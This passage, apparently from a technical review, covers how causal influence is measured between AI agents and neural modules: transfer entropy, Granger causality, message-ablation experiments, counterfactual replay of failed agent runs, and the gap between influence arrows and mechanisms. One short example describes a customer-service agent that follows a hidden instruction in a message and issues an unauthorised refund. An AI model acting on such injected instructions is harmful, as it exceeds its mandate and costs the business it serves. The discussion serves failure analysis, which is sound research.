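| Day | Demand signal | A's price | B's price |
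|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | | |
| 2 | −1 | | |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 13 |
| 6 | −2 | 11 | 10 |

Every day, B charges exactly what A charged the day before. Anyone without the demand data would conclude that B copies A, as in the earlier example of a driver that reaches two series at different times. Some noise doesn't remove this apparent influence. If the signal is high or low with even odds each day, and each agent misreads it one day in ten, A's previous price matches B's current one 82% of the time. TE is then 0.32 bit from A to B and zero from B to A. Both are zero after conditioning on the demand signal.

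The same prices fit two other stories. In one, B really does watch A and match its price a day later. In the other, A wants to charge what B will charge. It has learned that B follows demand with a two-day delay, so it sets today's price at the level it expects from B tomorrow. A then depends on B, and the arrow from A to B points the wrong way. Holding one agent's price fixed for a few weeks would separate the three stories:

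| | Fix A's price | Fix B's price |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow demand | B carries on as before | A carries on as before |
| B copies A | B's price stops moving | A carries on as before |
| A anticipates B | B carries on as before | A stops following demand once it notices |

Some agents act on what they expect others to do. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* describes "resetting" strategies, in which a seller regularly raises its price in the hope that competitors will follow. Under Riedl's "think about others" prompt, one agent guessed 6 because it expected some of the others to go a little lower and some a little higher.

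Anticipation can also reverse the estimated direction of influence in text. For example, a coding agent may learn that its reviewer always asks for tests, and so open its message by saying it has added them. The reviewer then replies with comments on the tests. The coder's words help predict the reviewer's, so semantic TE runs from coder to reviewer, even though the coder mentioned tests only because the reviewer always asks for them.

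## Testing influence between agents by removing messages and replaying runs

If a coding agent mentions tests and a reviewer agent always asks for them, the coder will seem to influence the reviewer in the log. An experimenter can check this by deleting the coder's remark about tests and rerunning the reviewer. If the reviewer still comments on the tests, the remark predicted the comment but did not cause it.

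### What the other agent would have done

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built this kind of comparison into training. Their agents learned by trial and error to collect apples in two games where selfish play hurts the group, and some agents earned an extra reward for influencing the others. To calculate how much agent k influences agent j at one step, the researchers take j's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each of j's actions. They feed it other actions that k could have taken and leave everything else j sees unchanged:

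$$c = D_{KL}\Big[\,p(a_j\mid a_k, s_j)\ \Big\|\ \sum_{\tilde a_k} p(a_j\mid \tilde a_k, s_j)\,p(\tilde a_k\mid s_j)\Big]$$

$a_k$ is the action k took, $\tilde a_k$ ranges over the actions k could have taken, and $s_j$ is what j observes. $D_{KL}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, here in bits. Suppose j turns left 90% of the time when k moves and 10% of the time when k stands still, and k is equally likely to do either. Averaged over k's options, j turns left half of the time, and the influence is 0.53 bit whether k moves or stands still.

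If k moves nine times out of ten instead, j's average chance of turning left is 82%. Moving has an influence of only 0.04 bit, while standing still has an influence of 1.79 bits. The average influence falls to 0.21 bit, although j responds to k exactly as before. Jaques and colleagues prove that this average is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, given what j sees. Like the other information measures, it depends on how often the source takes each action as well as on how the target reacts.

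In both games, groups with the influence reward eventually collected significantly more than groups with ordinary training, and more than groups whose members could merely see one another's actions. One influencer learned to move only when going after an apple, so another agent could tell from its movement that there was an apple out of view.

This calculation needs direct access to j's policy. In a later version, each agent instead predicts the others' actions with a network trained on their past actions. The comparison then relies on forecasts, and a common driver could distort it as it distorts Granger causality (GC).

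### Blocking one message

With language agents, the usual approach is to change a message and run the system again. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, do this for teams of agents in which a program has decided who reads whom. They stop the message from agent u to agent v, keep the agents, prompts and other connections the same, and compare the team's score with and without it:

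$$\Delta = Q(\text{all connections}) - Q(\text{all except } u\to v)$$

Q is the average score over five runs. The overall measure combines the difference in Q (weight 0.8) with how much more the team's final answers vary when the message is missing (weight 0.2).

Li and colleagues call the score "Granger-style" because it measures what one source of information adds when the others remain available. But Granger causality is computed from existing recordings, whereas Li and colleagues rerun the system without the message, so the receiving agent may write something different, and so may every agent that reads its reply. The score is the intervention's total effect on the team's result. A message can change what the receiver writes and still score zero if the team's answer stays the same.

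Five runs give only a rough estimate. If a team answers a question correctly 80% of the time with or without a certain message, five runs with the message will still score higher than five without it 34% of the time by chance. Li and colleagues set negative differences to zero, so lucky and unlucky results do not cancel out on a single question. They train a network on the scores from 40 questions per benchmark, which should average out some of the noise, and use it to predict which connections a new team needs.

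The table gives the results of removing the connections and agents that the network ranked lowest, averaged over six reasoning and coding benchmarks. All the teams came from one design program.

| Removed | Accuracy (points) | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of connections | +0.42 | −1.7% |
| 75% of connections | +0.51 | −5.3% |
| 25% of connections and 20% of agents | +1.09 | −25.1% |
| 25% of connections and 40% of agents | −0.91 | −42.6% |

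The team could do without three quarters of its connections, but random removal mostly lowered accuracy in a test on two of the benchmarks, so the scores contain information about which messages matter. Most of the savings came from dropping agents, since an agent that receives fewer messages still does its own reasoning.

Across four design programs, removing 25% of connections and 20% of agents cut token use by 20.1% to 25.6% and raised average accuracy by 0.44 to 1.09 percentage points. Token use fell in all 24 combinations of program and benchmark, and accuracy rose in 16. The evidence for the accuracy gains is weaker because the two smallest benchmarks have 153 and 124 questions, so one answer changes accuracy by 0.65 or 0.81 points.

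Li and colleagues block one connection at a time, so if two agents send a third the same correct answer, both messages score zero because the third agent still has the other one. Removing both because of their low scores would then make the team perform worse. Li and colleagues also run the reduced team as a whole, which would reveal the damage but not which pair of messages caused it.

### Inside the agent that reads the message

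Each message in Batra and colleagues' debates contains an answer and an argument, so they removed one or the other. They measured how far each version shifted the receiving agent from its own earlier answer X towards a peer's answer Y, using the margin log p(Y) − log p(X). With Qwen3.5-9B, the full message raised the margin by 1.95, which multiplies the odds of Y over X by about seven. The answer alone raised it by 0.59 and the argument alone by 1.31.

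For Qwen, the two parts add up almost exactly to the whole. For Llama-3.1-8B, their sum falls 0.69 short of the whole, so some of the influence requires both parts together. For Gemma-4-E4B, the sum exceeds the whole by 0.43, which suggests that the parts overlap.

Batra and colleagues also showed agents a peer's reply labelled as their own previous reply, with the wording unchanged. This raised the margin towards that text by 0.75 to 1.30 in the three models, while moving the text elsewhere in the prompt changed the margin by at most 0.03. Logs of ordinary runs could not separate the effect of the label from that of the text, because the label always matches the author in those runs.

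To find where the influence enters, they blocked attention to the disagreeing peers' messages from every later position in the prompt, at every layer where attention can be blocked. They measured the resulting drop in the margin as a percentage of the drop from replacing the messages with neutral filler of the same length.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers that accept a block | 8 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 42 of 42 |
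| Share of the peers' influence removed | 80% | 132% | 117% |

Batra and colleagues interpret the values above 100% as all of the influence. In Qwen, the other 24 layers carry earlier text forward in a recurrent state, which blocking attention does not interrupt. The remaining fifth of the influence probably travels that way, so a study of attention alone would underestimate how much one agent affects another.

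Blocking attention to the peers' messages from only the answer position removed about 20% to 30% of their influence. Most of the influence therefore enters earlier, while the model processes the text between those messages and its answer, and is then carried forward. Semantic transfer entropy does not block this kind of route.

Because the agents are language models, an experimenter can also replace a peer's message with the peer's internal state, a form of activation patching between agents. Batra and colleagues took the sender's state at the point of decision and wrote it into the receiver. With Qwen as the sender and Llama as the receiver, this moved the margin at most about 0.11 times as much as the written response did. For the other two pairs of models, the ratio was about 0.04 or less.

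Neither a random vector of the same size nor a state from another debate had an effect, so the small transfer is real. The transfer moved the receiver towards the sender's answer even when that answer was wrong. The effect is probably small because a single state at a single position contains little of what an argument conveys. The difficulty of translating between models does not seem to be the main reason, since transplants within one model showed a similar pattern.

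These experiments also bear on whether agents who agree have each worked out the answer. If ρ is the correlation between three agents' errors, a majority vote among them is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, three agents are worth 1.5. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left three agents worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters, against 1.70 to 2.10 for agents who reconsidered alone. Three rounds of debate also made unanimous wrong answers more common than reconsidering alone did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

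Jaques and colleagues expected influential messages to be useful because the agents receiving them earned rewards only from the game and could ignore anything that didn't help. Language models already tend to respond to text, and the debates show that a message can strongly influence them without improving their answers.

### Persuasion across a network

An agent in a network can hear a view from its source or from another agent that repeats it. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) simulates this with 18 to 42 agents connected like real groups of Twitter users. One agent argues for a policy statement, or two agents argue for opposite sides, and the rest read a limited feed and can post, repost, comment or like. After each of ten rounds, every agent except the persuaders answers a seven-point question about the statement, scored from 0 (against) to 1 (for). The 4,400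 runs cover both settings, five networks, four language models and 55 statements, with two runs of each combination.

The simulator records who saw what, so the researchers could count how often each agent saw a persuader's own posts and how often it saw the same view relayed by a third agent. They regressed the next change in the agent's score on these counts. The table gives the score change per exposure when two persuaders competed, as a range across the four models.

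| | Seen directly | Relayed by another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader in favour | +0.0025 to +0.0055 | −0.0003 to +0.0005 |
| Persuader against | −0.0037 to −0.0069 | −0.0004 to −0.0053 |

Agents saw each persuader's own posts about 50 times in a run, so if the direct associations are causal, they add up to between a fifth and a third of the scale. Relayed posts against the statement have a smaller association, but it is significant for all four models.

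With a single persuader, the coefficients are close to zero and their signs vary, although many agents' views moved a long way. With GPT-4o, 53.4% of agents ended in favour after moving at least 0.10 in that direction. A likely reason for the near-zero coefficients is that, in this design, agents closer to the persuader in the network started out closer to its view, so those who probably saw most of its posts had the least room to move. The paper acknowledges that starting views and network position are entangled, and describes its coefficients as associations, not randomised causal effects.

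The comparison between one persuader and two is closer to an experiment, since the researchers chose who would argue. With GPT-4o, adding an opponent raised the share of agents who ended up against the statement from 4.5% to 25.5%. But this also changed the formula for the starting views, so the difference is not due to the opponent's messages alone. To measure the effect of relaying, an experimenter could rerun the same network and hide the reposts from a random half of the agents.

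Reading the messages would be a poor substitute for either measurement. By the second or third round, 94.0% of the agents' messages used a persuasive technique that a persuader had already used, but agents announced a change of mind in only 0.18% of messages.

### Which step caused a failure

The same idea applies to failed runs. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, that a made-up fact or a misdirected message can spread through later rounds until the original mistake is hard to find. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an error decisive if correcting that agent's action at that step would turn the failure into a success. They define the root cause as the earliest decisive error.

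In one example, a coordinating agent notes at step 14 that a place must be within a five-minute walk, a web-browsing agent overlooks this at step 16, and the violation appears at step 19. Correcting step 16 would probably save the run. If a clearer instruction at step 14 would also have saved it, the coordinator is at fault under the definition.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) carries out the thought experiment with replays. In its example, a customer-service agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call is the harmful action, but the agent had already committed to it one step earlier, when it decided to issue the refund.

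Shah's program keeps the recorded actions up to some step, lets the agent choose again at that step, continues the run from there, and repeats this many times. It can also force a particular action, change what a tool returned, edit the history, or switch to another model. Resampling, which means choosing again under the same conditions, tests whether the run could have gone differently from that point.

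Resampling a step also changes everything after it. Suppose a run has three steps and only the second matters. The agent gets that step wrong 70% of the time, and did so in the run under study.

| Step resampled | Steps that may change | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 70% |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% |

Step 1 seems to matter as much as step 2, but only because replacing step 1 means step 2 is chosen again too. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference, which here is step 2. The usual definition suggests looking for the earliest step whose replacement rescues the run, but with an agent like this, that would often blame the wrong step. If the experimenter tried three replacements of the irrelevant step 1, there would be a 66% chance that at least one led to success.

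Resampling can also miss a cause. If an agent makes the same mistake every time it reaches a certain step, resampling that step changes nothing, even though correcting it would have made the run succeed. An experimenter who wants to repair the agent should therefore also force a correct action.

### Dividing the blame

Some runs fail only if two steps both go wrong. Suppose steps A and B each go wrong 30% of the time, and both went wrong in the run under study. The experimenter can keep either step as it was and resample the other.

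| Steps held as they were | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9% |
| A only | 30% |
| B only | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

Holding A adds 21 points if B is free to change and 70 points if B is already held. The Shapley value, a game theory rule for sharing a result among contributors, averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. It gives A and B 45.5 points each, which add up to the full 91. On a simulated system of this kind, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about zero for a third step that had no effect.

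The equal shares are useful for dividing credit, but they can mislead someone who wants to prevent the failure, since correcting either mistake alone would have prevented it. The calculation also grows quickly with the length of the run, and a run of 20 steps has over a million combinations of steps. Shah samples the orders at random to reduce the computation. Both accuracy tests used small simulated systems with a known answer, so they show that the arithmetic works but not how accurate the method would be on real agents.

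*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces steps of a failed run with corrections. A language model receives each step along with the failure and proposes three small changes to the step. A step counts as responsible if at least one change turns the failure into a success. Across four benchmarks, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%).

| Benchmark | Failures repaired | How the researchers checked the repair |
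|---|---|---|
| Programming | 201 of 488 | Ran the code |
| School mathematics | 173 of 330 | Predicted the outcome |
| Web questions | 32 of 146 | Predicted the outcome |
| Medical questions | 149 of 335 | Predicted the outcome |

Only the programming repairs were therefore tested in an actual run, and the other 354 are predictions of what a run would have produced. The reported rise in accuracy on the medical questions, from 30.8% to 61.6%, counts every predicted repair as a success. Even a successful repair may not be at the step that went wrong, because a language model that knows the run failed may be able to insert the right answer at almost any step.

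### Reading the log instead

Replays are slow, so many developers would rather give the log to a language model and ask which step was at fault. Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, tests this by comparing the model's choice with a labelled step and agent. According to Bonagiri and colleagues, the best models at first named the right step only 14.2% of the time. The method of Wang, Wu and colleagues, which first organises the log into a graph of subtasks, agents and steps, does better:

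| Systems | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Designed by hand | 77.59% | 29.31% |
| Designed by an algorithm | 76.80% | 52.00% |

The method is good at identifying the agent but misses the step in at least about half of the runs. This may be enough to decide whose prompt needs work, but not which message to change.

Replays can also help train a model to read logs. *AgenTracer* (2025) labels failed runs by replaying them with changes and by planting faults, then trains a small model on the labels. On Who&When, this model beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18%. The successor benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), replays the first part of a successful run exactly, plants an error and continues the run. It uses this method on a larger scale, with 12,326 failures from 26 benchmarks. Because the errors are planted, the labels are known, though natural mistakes may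 be harder to spot.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that logs alone cannot show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They want anyone who blames a failure on part of an agent's history to restore the agent to a point in the middle of the run, change only that part, and let the run continue. They also accept a method that needs less computation, such as a log reader, if its makers have tested it against real replays and report its errors.

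Their own attempt with a safety benchmark illustrates the problem. The benchmark delivers the attack through a reply from an online service in 84.6% of its tasks. Of the runs in which an attack led an agent to an unsafe action, 84.9% had received it that way, so this high share alone doesn't show that such replies are especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they found no clear difference between service replies and other routes.

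They list four useful changes to a history: repairing its errors, attributing the same text to another source, substituting harmless text of the same length, and planting an error. In one experiment they describe, language agents played a repeated game in which cooperation had collapsed to 6.9%. Replacing all but two of the 80 recorded rounds with invented cooperative ones raised cooperation to 97.4% for one model. This showed that the history was keeping cooperation down, which could not have been established from a log of the original games.

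Their requirement seems right for claims about why a particular run failed. But a log reader that identifies the right agent three times out of four is still useful to a developer who only needs to know where to look first, and it takes much less compute than replaying runs.

### Reruns that differ and runs that nobody can repeat

Restoring an agent to an earlier point does not always reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, restored each one, and continued with a fixed rule in place of a language model. The five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time.

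The saved state omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that decides when a tool fails. Saving that position too made every copy match the original. Comparing copies with each other would never have exposed the mistake. Neither would comparing final results, which were always the same because the rule kept retrying until the tool worked.

Language models also add randomness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of four replies matched the original, whereas all 34 replies matched on a server they controlled. With a hosted model, an experimenter usually has to compare many runs with the message to many without it.

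Measuring a message's influence by removing it and replaying the run takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 80% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 290 runs with the message and 290 without. Testing each of ten steps to this standard takes about 3,000 runs, not counting tests of pairs of steps.

The measured effect of removing even one message also depends on how it is removed. An empty space may confuse an agent that always receives a reply, and filler text may distract it. Batra and colleagues found that blocking attention to a message lowered the margin more than filler did in two of their three models.

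Editing a history can also create impossible situations. If an agent deleted a file by mistake and the experimenter removes the deletion from its history, the agent will look for a file that no longer exists, and its confusion will be a result of the edit. The experimenter has to restore the file too, or return to a point before the deletion.

Nobody can exactly repeat a negotiation with a person who remembers the first one, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects. A developer can replay the run with simulated tools, but the reliability of the result then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

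An operator of a live system can instead withhold a random share of low-risk messages as the agents work. Comparing the runs that received a message with those that did not gives the message's average effect without any replay, but it does not show why a particular run failed.

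## What a directed arrow says about mechanism

An operator can establish that one agent affects another, and by how much on average, by withholding messages at random. Even if the result is correct, the mechanism is still unknown, because an arrow gives only two parts and a direction, while a mechanism consists of all the parts, the operations they perform and how these combine to produce the behaviour.

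### One arrow, several computations

Toss a fair coin x at every step, and let y be 0 or 1, starting at 0. Three different rules for y's next value give the same arrow:

| Rule for y's next value | What y contains | TE from x to y | Effect of flipping one toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy x | The last toss | 1 bit | y differs at the next step only |
| Invert x | The opposite of the last toss | 1 bit | y differs at the next step only |
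| Change y if x is 1, otherwise keep it | Whether the number of 1s so far is odd | 1 bit | y differs at every later step |

Under each rule, y's own past gives only even odds on its next value, and x determines that value, so transfer entropy (TE) is 1 bit. An intervention can distinguish the rules, but only if the experimenter records enough. Reversing the result of one toss changes y at the next step under every rule. The direction of that change distinguishes copying from inverting, but identifying the running count requires recording later steps too.

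Simulated neurons behave similarly. Kispersky and colleagues connected three of them in a ring in which each inhibited the next, and Granger causality (GC) along the three connections was 0.012, 0.017 and 0.011. When they switched the connections to excitatory, so that each neuron made the next more likely to fire, they got the same three values.

Influence may also pass through an unrecorded intermediary, z. Suppose that in one system z equals x, and y equals z plus noise. In another, z equals 2x, and y equals half of z plus the same noise. The records of x and y are the same in both systems, and so is the effect on y of setting x. Finding z and raising it by 1 would reveal the difference, because y would rise by 1 in the first system and by 0.5 in the second. Between agents, z might be a tool that summarises one agent's report before another reads it.

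Measuring F from a whole module has a further problem, because F stays the same under any reversible linear mixing of the module's units. Suppose a module has two units, x₁ and x₂, both white noise with variance 1, and y is the previous step's x₁ plus noise of variance 1. F from the module to y is then ln 2. Now replace the units with u₁ = x₁ + x₂ and u₂ = x₁ − x₂, and let y take in half of each. The halves add up to x₁, so y behaves as before and F is still ln 2, even though y now takes input from both units instead of one.

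In the original module, x₂ is irrelevant and removing x₁ eliminates all the influence. In the mixed module, both units matter equally. Testing the units one at a time gives F values of 0.69 and 0 for the original module and 0.29 each for the mixed module, so F for a whole module cannot identify the units that matter.

### The dispute over the receiver

Neuroscientists have argued about whether anyone should expect Granger causality (GC) to reveal mechanisms. In *A study of problems encountered in Granger causality analysis*, Stokes and Purdon (2017) raised the statistical objection that fitting the full and restricted models separately gives estimates with a large bias or a large variance. They also raised the conceptual objection that GC does not account for the receiving side. Stokes had already derived this result in a 2015 thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of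 neuroscience data*, and called it counter-intuitive that GC does not depend on the size of the receiver's response.

Researchers can split Granger causality (GC) by frequency to see at which rhythms an influence acts. In one simulated example, the sender resonates at 50 Hz and the receiver at 10, 30 or 50 Hz. Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, repeated the calculation and confirmed that the GC profile across frequencies is the same for all three receivers.

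Faes and colleagues consider this reasonable. A measure closely related to GC gives the share of the receiver's power at each frequency that comes from the sender. Multiplying that share by the receiver's total power at the same frequency gives the amount of power that comes from the sender, which does differ between the three cases. A researcher can therefore distinguish the cases, but only by reporting more than the GC profile.

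Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, replied that researchers had already solved the statistical problem by fitting only the full model and deriving the restricted model from it. When they applied this method to 10,000 simulated series from one of Stokes and Purdon's examples, the exaggerated bias and variance disappeared.

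They accepted that GC is independent of the receiver's dynamics, which they traced to its invariance under certain transformations of the data, but they questioned why this should matter. In their view, someone who wants a mechanism should use a method such as dynamic causal modelling, which compares explicit models of a circuit and needs a short list of well-motivated hypotheses to start from. GC measures "directed information flow" and needs few assumptions about the system, so it suits exploration.

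Stokes and Purdon (2017) conceded the statistical point in their rejoinder, *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, and regretted having missed the earlier papers, though they noted that many analysts still fit two separate models. They maintained their other objection, that someone who studies a brain rhythm wants to explain the rhythm of the receiving area, and GC leaves out the dynamics that shape it. They also doubted that researchers keep information flow and mechanism apart in practice, since it is tempting to interpret a result as a mechanism. They asked analysts to pay more attention to the fitted model, which many papers do not publish.

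Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, answered that this request rests on a misunderstanding of the model. The regression is used to approximate transfer entropy, just as a regression line can be used to calculate a correlation, and it does not represent anything physical.

Both sides recommend the single fit, so the statistical question is settled. On the conceptual question, Barnett and colleagues are right about what GC measures, and leaving out the receiver's dynamics is not a flaw in a measure of predictive influence. But their answer does not help someone who wants to know how far a disturbance in X will carry through Y, and the phrase "information flow" can mislead readers in the way that worries Stokes and Purdon.

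*When Two Become One* (2012) argues that TE should be used only to test whether a causal interaction exists, and that other quantities should measure its strength. It also objects to the common practice of comparing the two directions between a pair of processes. When each process drives the other, the undisturbed system has no separate effect of one on the other to compare. This applies to a slow and a fast module that read each other's states. An experimenter can still set one module from outside and measure the result, but this interrupts the loop between them.

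### A receiver with a long memory

The linear example from the introduction to GC shows how much the receiver can matter. In that example, y keeps half of its value at each step and adds the previous step's x and some noise. We now raise the share that y keeps, which we call its memory, from 0.5 to 0.95.

F stays at ln 2 when the coefficient on y(t) rises from 0.5 to 0.95, because a forecaster who knows y(t) can subtract its contribution exactly in both cases, leaving x plus noise.

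The effect of x does change. If someone pushes x up by 1 at a single step, y is higher by 1 at the next step. With a memory of a, it is still higher by a one step later, then by a², and so on. The total is

$$1 + a + a^2 + a^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-a}$$

| | Memory 0.5 | Memory 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| F from x to y | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Effect of the push after 1 step | 1 | 1 |
| Effect after 10 steps | 0.002 | 0.63 |
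| Effect summed over all steps | 2 | 20 |
| F for a forecast two steps ahead | 0.11 | 0.27 |

A faulty x would barely affect y ten steps later in one system but would throw it far off course in the other. Forecasting two steps ahead distinguishes the systems because some of x's effect on y remains by then, but the two values of F differ by a factor of about 2.6, not 10.

The regression behind F already contains the missing facts in its weights, which are 0.95 for y's past and 1 for x's. This is a good reason to publish the fitted model, as Stokes and Purdon advise. But using those weights to calculate the effect of a push requires causal assumptions that F alone does not, above all that there is no hidden common driver.

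In the linear example, the receiver's memory has no effect on F, but its sensitivity to input does, because the weight c combines sensitivity with connection strength. This is compatible with the crab circuit, where Kispersky and colleagues concluded that GC mixes the strength of a connection with the properties of the receiving neuron. A real neuron's sensitivity also depends on its current activity, so GC can change while the wiring stays the same.

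Pelle, Piermaria and colleagues (2026), in *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate*, simulated two brain regions connected in both directions. They kept the connections fixed and raised the outside input to one region. Granger causality (GC) from that region to the other grew from almost nothing, then fell abruptly to zero. A region that is nearly silent, or as active as it can be, sends an almost constant signal, which does not help predict the other region's activity.

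GC did follow changes in a connection when other conditions stayed the same. Strengthening one connection sixfold raised GC along it from 0.2 to 2.0 in one software package and from about 0.15 to 1 in another. The paper concludes that GC can indicate relative changes in a connection, but its absolute value depends on the rhythm and on how active the regions are.

### A chip that engineers understand

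The processor that Jonas and Kording simulated is a useful test because engineers know its mechanism at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off. For an addition, those signals send two stored numbers to an arithmetic unit and store the result.

Jonas and Kording averaged the switching of transistors in five regions of the chip while it started three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The regions covered two parts of the decoder, the registers (which hold the numbers in use), the accumulator (which holds results of arithmetic) and the status bits (which record facts about the latest operation). Conditional GC between the regions was partly right:

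| Connection | Conditional GC | Actual chip |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder to status bits | Found | Present |
| Registers to accumulator | Found | Present |
| Between the two parts of the decoder | Found in *Donkey Kong* | Absent |
| Accumulator to registers | Missed in *Pitfall* | Present |

Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. Forcing on any one of 1,565 transistors stopped none of the games. Another 1,560 each stopped all three, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped just one.

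Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call some of those 186 "*Donkey Kong* transistors", because transistors belong to small general circuits such as adders, and a different game would produce a different list. The 1,565 may still be useful, because the experiment covered only the start of each game with nobody playing, and forcing a transistor on does nothing if it would have been on anyway.

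The damage is better evidence of causal effects than the GC arrows, because the chip really did stop when those 1,560 transistors failed. Neither result comes close to the engineers' description. A correct arrow from the decoder to the status bits does not show what the status bits record, and a list of essential transistors does not show that some of them add numbers. More data would not have helped, because Jonas and Kording already had the state of every transistor at every moment. They expect more from experiments that control exactly which instructions the chip is running, and from theories of what to look for, such as an adder.

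The arrows come from activity averaged over areas of a clocked machine. This is a hard case for GC, so the mixed result does not estimate how often GC would fail on a trained network.

### Where one module ends and another begins

Jonas and Kording could choose sensible regions because engineers have named every module of the chip and know which area it covers. They note that specialists disagree about how to divide the brain. The choice of regions affects the arrows as well as their labels.

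Take the earlier chain, in which x affects z and z affects y, each one step later and with noise of variance 1. Three ways of dividing it into two modules give three different results:

| Module A | Module B | F from A to B | F from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and z | y | 1.10 | 0 |
| x | z and y | 0.69 | 0 |
| x and y | z | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If x and y are in one module and z is in the other, the two modules seem to influence each other equally. Both arrows are correct, since x affects z and z affects y. Someone who saw only the two arrows might look for a feedback loop, but no signal returns to where it started.

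The equations of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model divide its state into a slow and a fast part, but a researcher could instead treat each cell of the puzzle, with its slow and fast numbers together, as a module. For agents, a shared file is often hard to classify. An arrow runs from writer to reader if the file counts as part of the agent that writes it, but if the file counts as a separate component, the arrow between the agents disappears once the analyst conditions on it.

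### Finding modules by what they relay

One way to avoid drawing boundaries by hand is to look for groups of units that carry information about a particular part of the task. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, define relay information for this purpose:

$$I_R = I(X_{in};\,X_{out};\,Y_R \mid Y_0)$$

$X_{in}$ is the correct answer for an input, and $X_{out}$ is the network's answer. $Y_R$ is a group of hidden units, and $Y_0$ contains the other hidden units. The formula gives the information that $X_{in}$, $X_{out}$ and $Y_R$ all share, given $Y_0$. Conditioning on $Y_0$ prevents a unit that merely copies a relay from being counted as a relay.

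They tested it on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 20 hidden units in a single layer. Twenty units form more than a million possible groups. Their search starts with all 20 units and repeatedly drops the one whose removal loses the least information. This takes 210 calculation steps and about 30 seconds, while measuring every group takes 24 hours. Fewer than 0.9% of groups did at least as well as the ones it chose.

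To build a network with known modules, Hintze and Adami trained ten networks with two hidden units each, one network per digit, and joined them. The method correctly identified the pair of hidden units for each digit. An ordinary network trained on all the digits at once had no such modules. Information about each digit was spread over many units, and any groups would have overlapped heavily.

They then disabled groups of units by setting them to zero. Relay information accounted for at least 75% of the variation in the resulting damage in the joined network, and at least 45% in the ordinary one. The weaker result is consistent with the ordinary network storing the same information in several places. A search that drops one unit at a time handles such redundancy badly. If three units relay a digit and two others duplicate their information, removing any one of the five loses nothing, so the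 search has no basis for choosing among them and may end with either the three or the two.

Applying this to recurrent modules would take more work, which Hintze and Adami leave to future research. Information passes through the hidden layer of their networks only once, but a recurrent state passes it around repeatedly, so a group that relays information at one step might not do so at the next.

Size is another obstacle. Hintze and Adami suggest that 1,000 units would take about 24 hours, but the number of training images may be a tighter limit than computing time. They reduce each unit's activity to 0 or 1, and even 30 units switching on and off at random would give almost every one of their 60,000 training images its own pattern. Those units would therefore appear to identify the images almost perfectly.

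### From an arrow to a mechanism

A relay measure is more informative than an arrow because it specifies what the information is about. A mechanistic claim must also describe the operation the receiver performs and predict the results of untried interventions.

A one-bit adder in the chip meets all these conditions. It receives two bits and outputs their sum and a carry. If an experimenter forces both inputs to 1, the sum should be 0 and the carry 1, even if that combination never occurred in the recordings. As a demanding test of such an account, Jonas and Kording mention replacing the part with a synthetic one built from it and checking whether the system still works. The account can leave out a lot of detail, as the engineers' description of how the processor adds two registers leaves out individual transistors.

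The coin example shows how predictions can distinguish rival mechanisms. Suppose the experimenter flips the tosses at steps 3 and 7. If y copies x, it will differ from the undisturbed run at steps 4 and 8. If y keeps a running count, it will differ from the undisturbed run from step 4 to step 7 and then match it again, because the second flip cancels the first.

A mechanistic claim about the two modules of a Sudoku network might be that the fast module passes on candidate digits and the slow module keeps those that fit the row, column and box. This claim is only an illustration, but an experimenter who knew how the fast state represents a digit could test it by inserting digits into that state. If the claim were true, the slow module would reject a digit that repeats one in the same row and accept a wrong digit that breaks no rule yet. If it accepted both, it would be storing digits without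 checking them, although the arrow from fast to slow would be just as strong.

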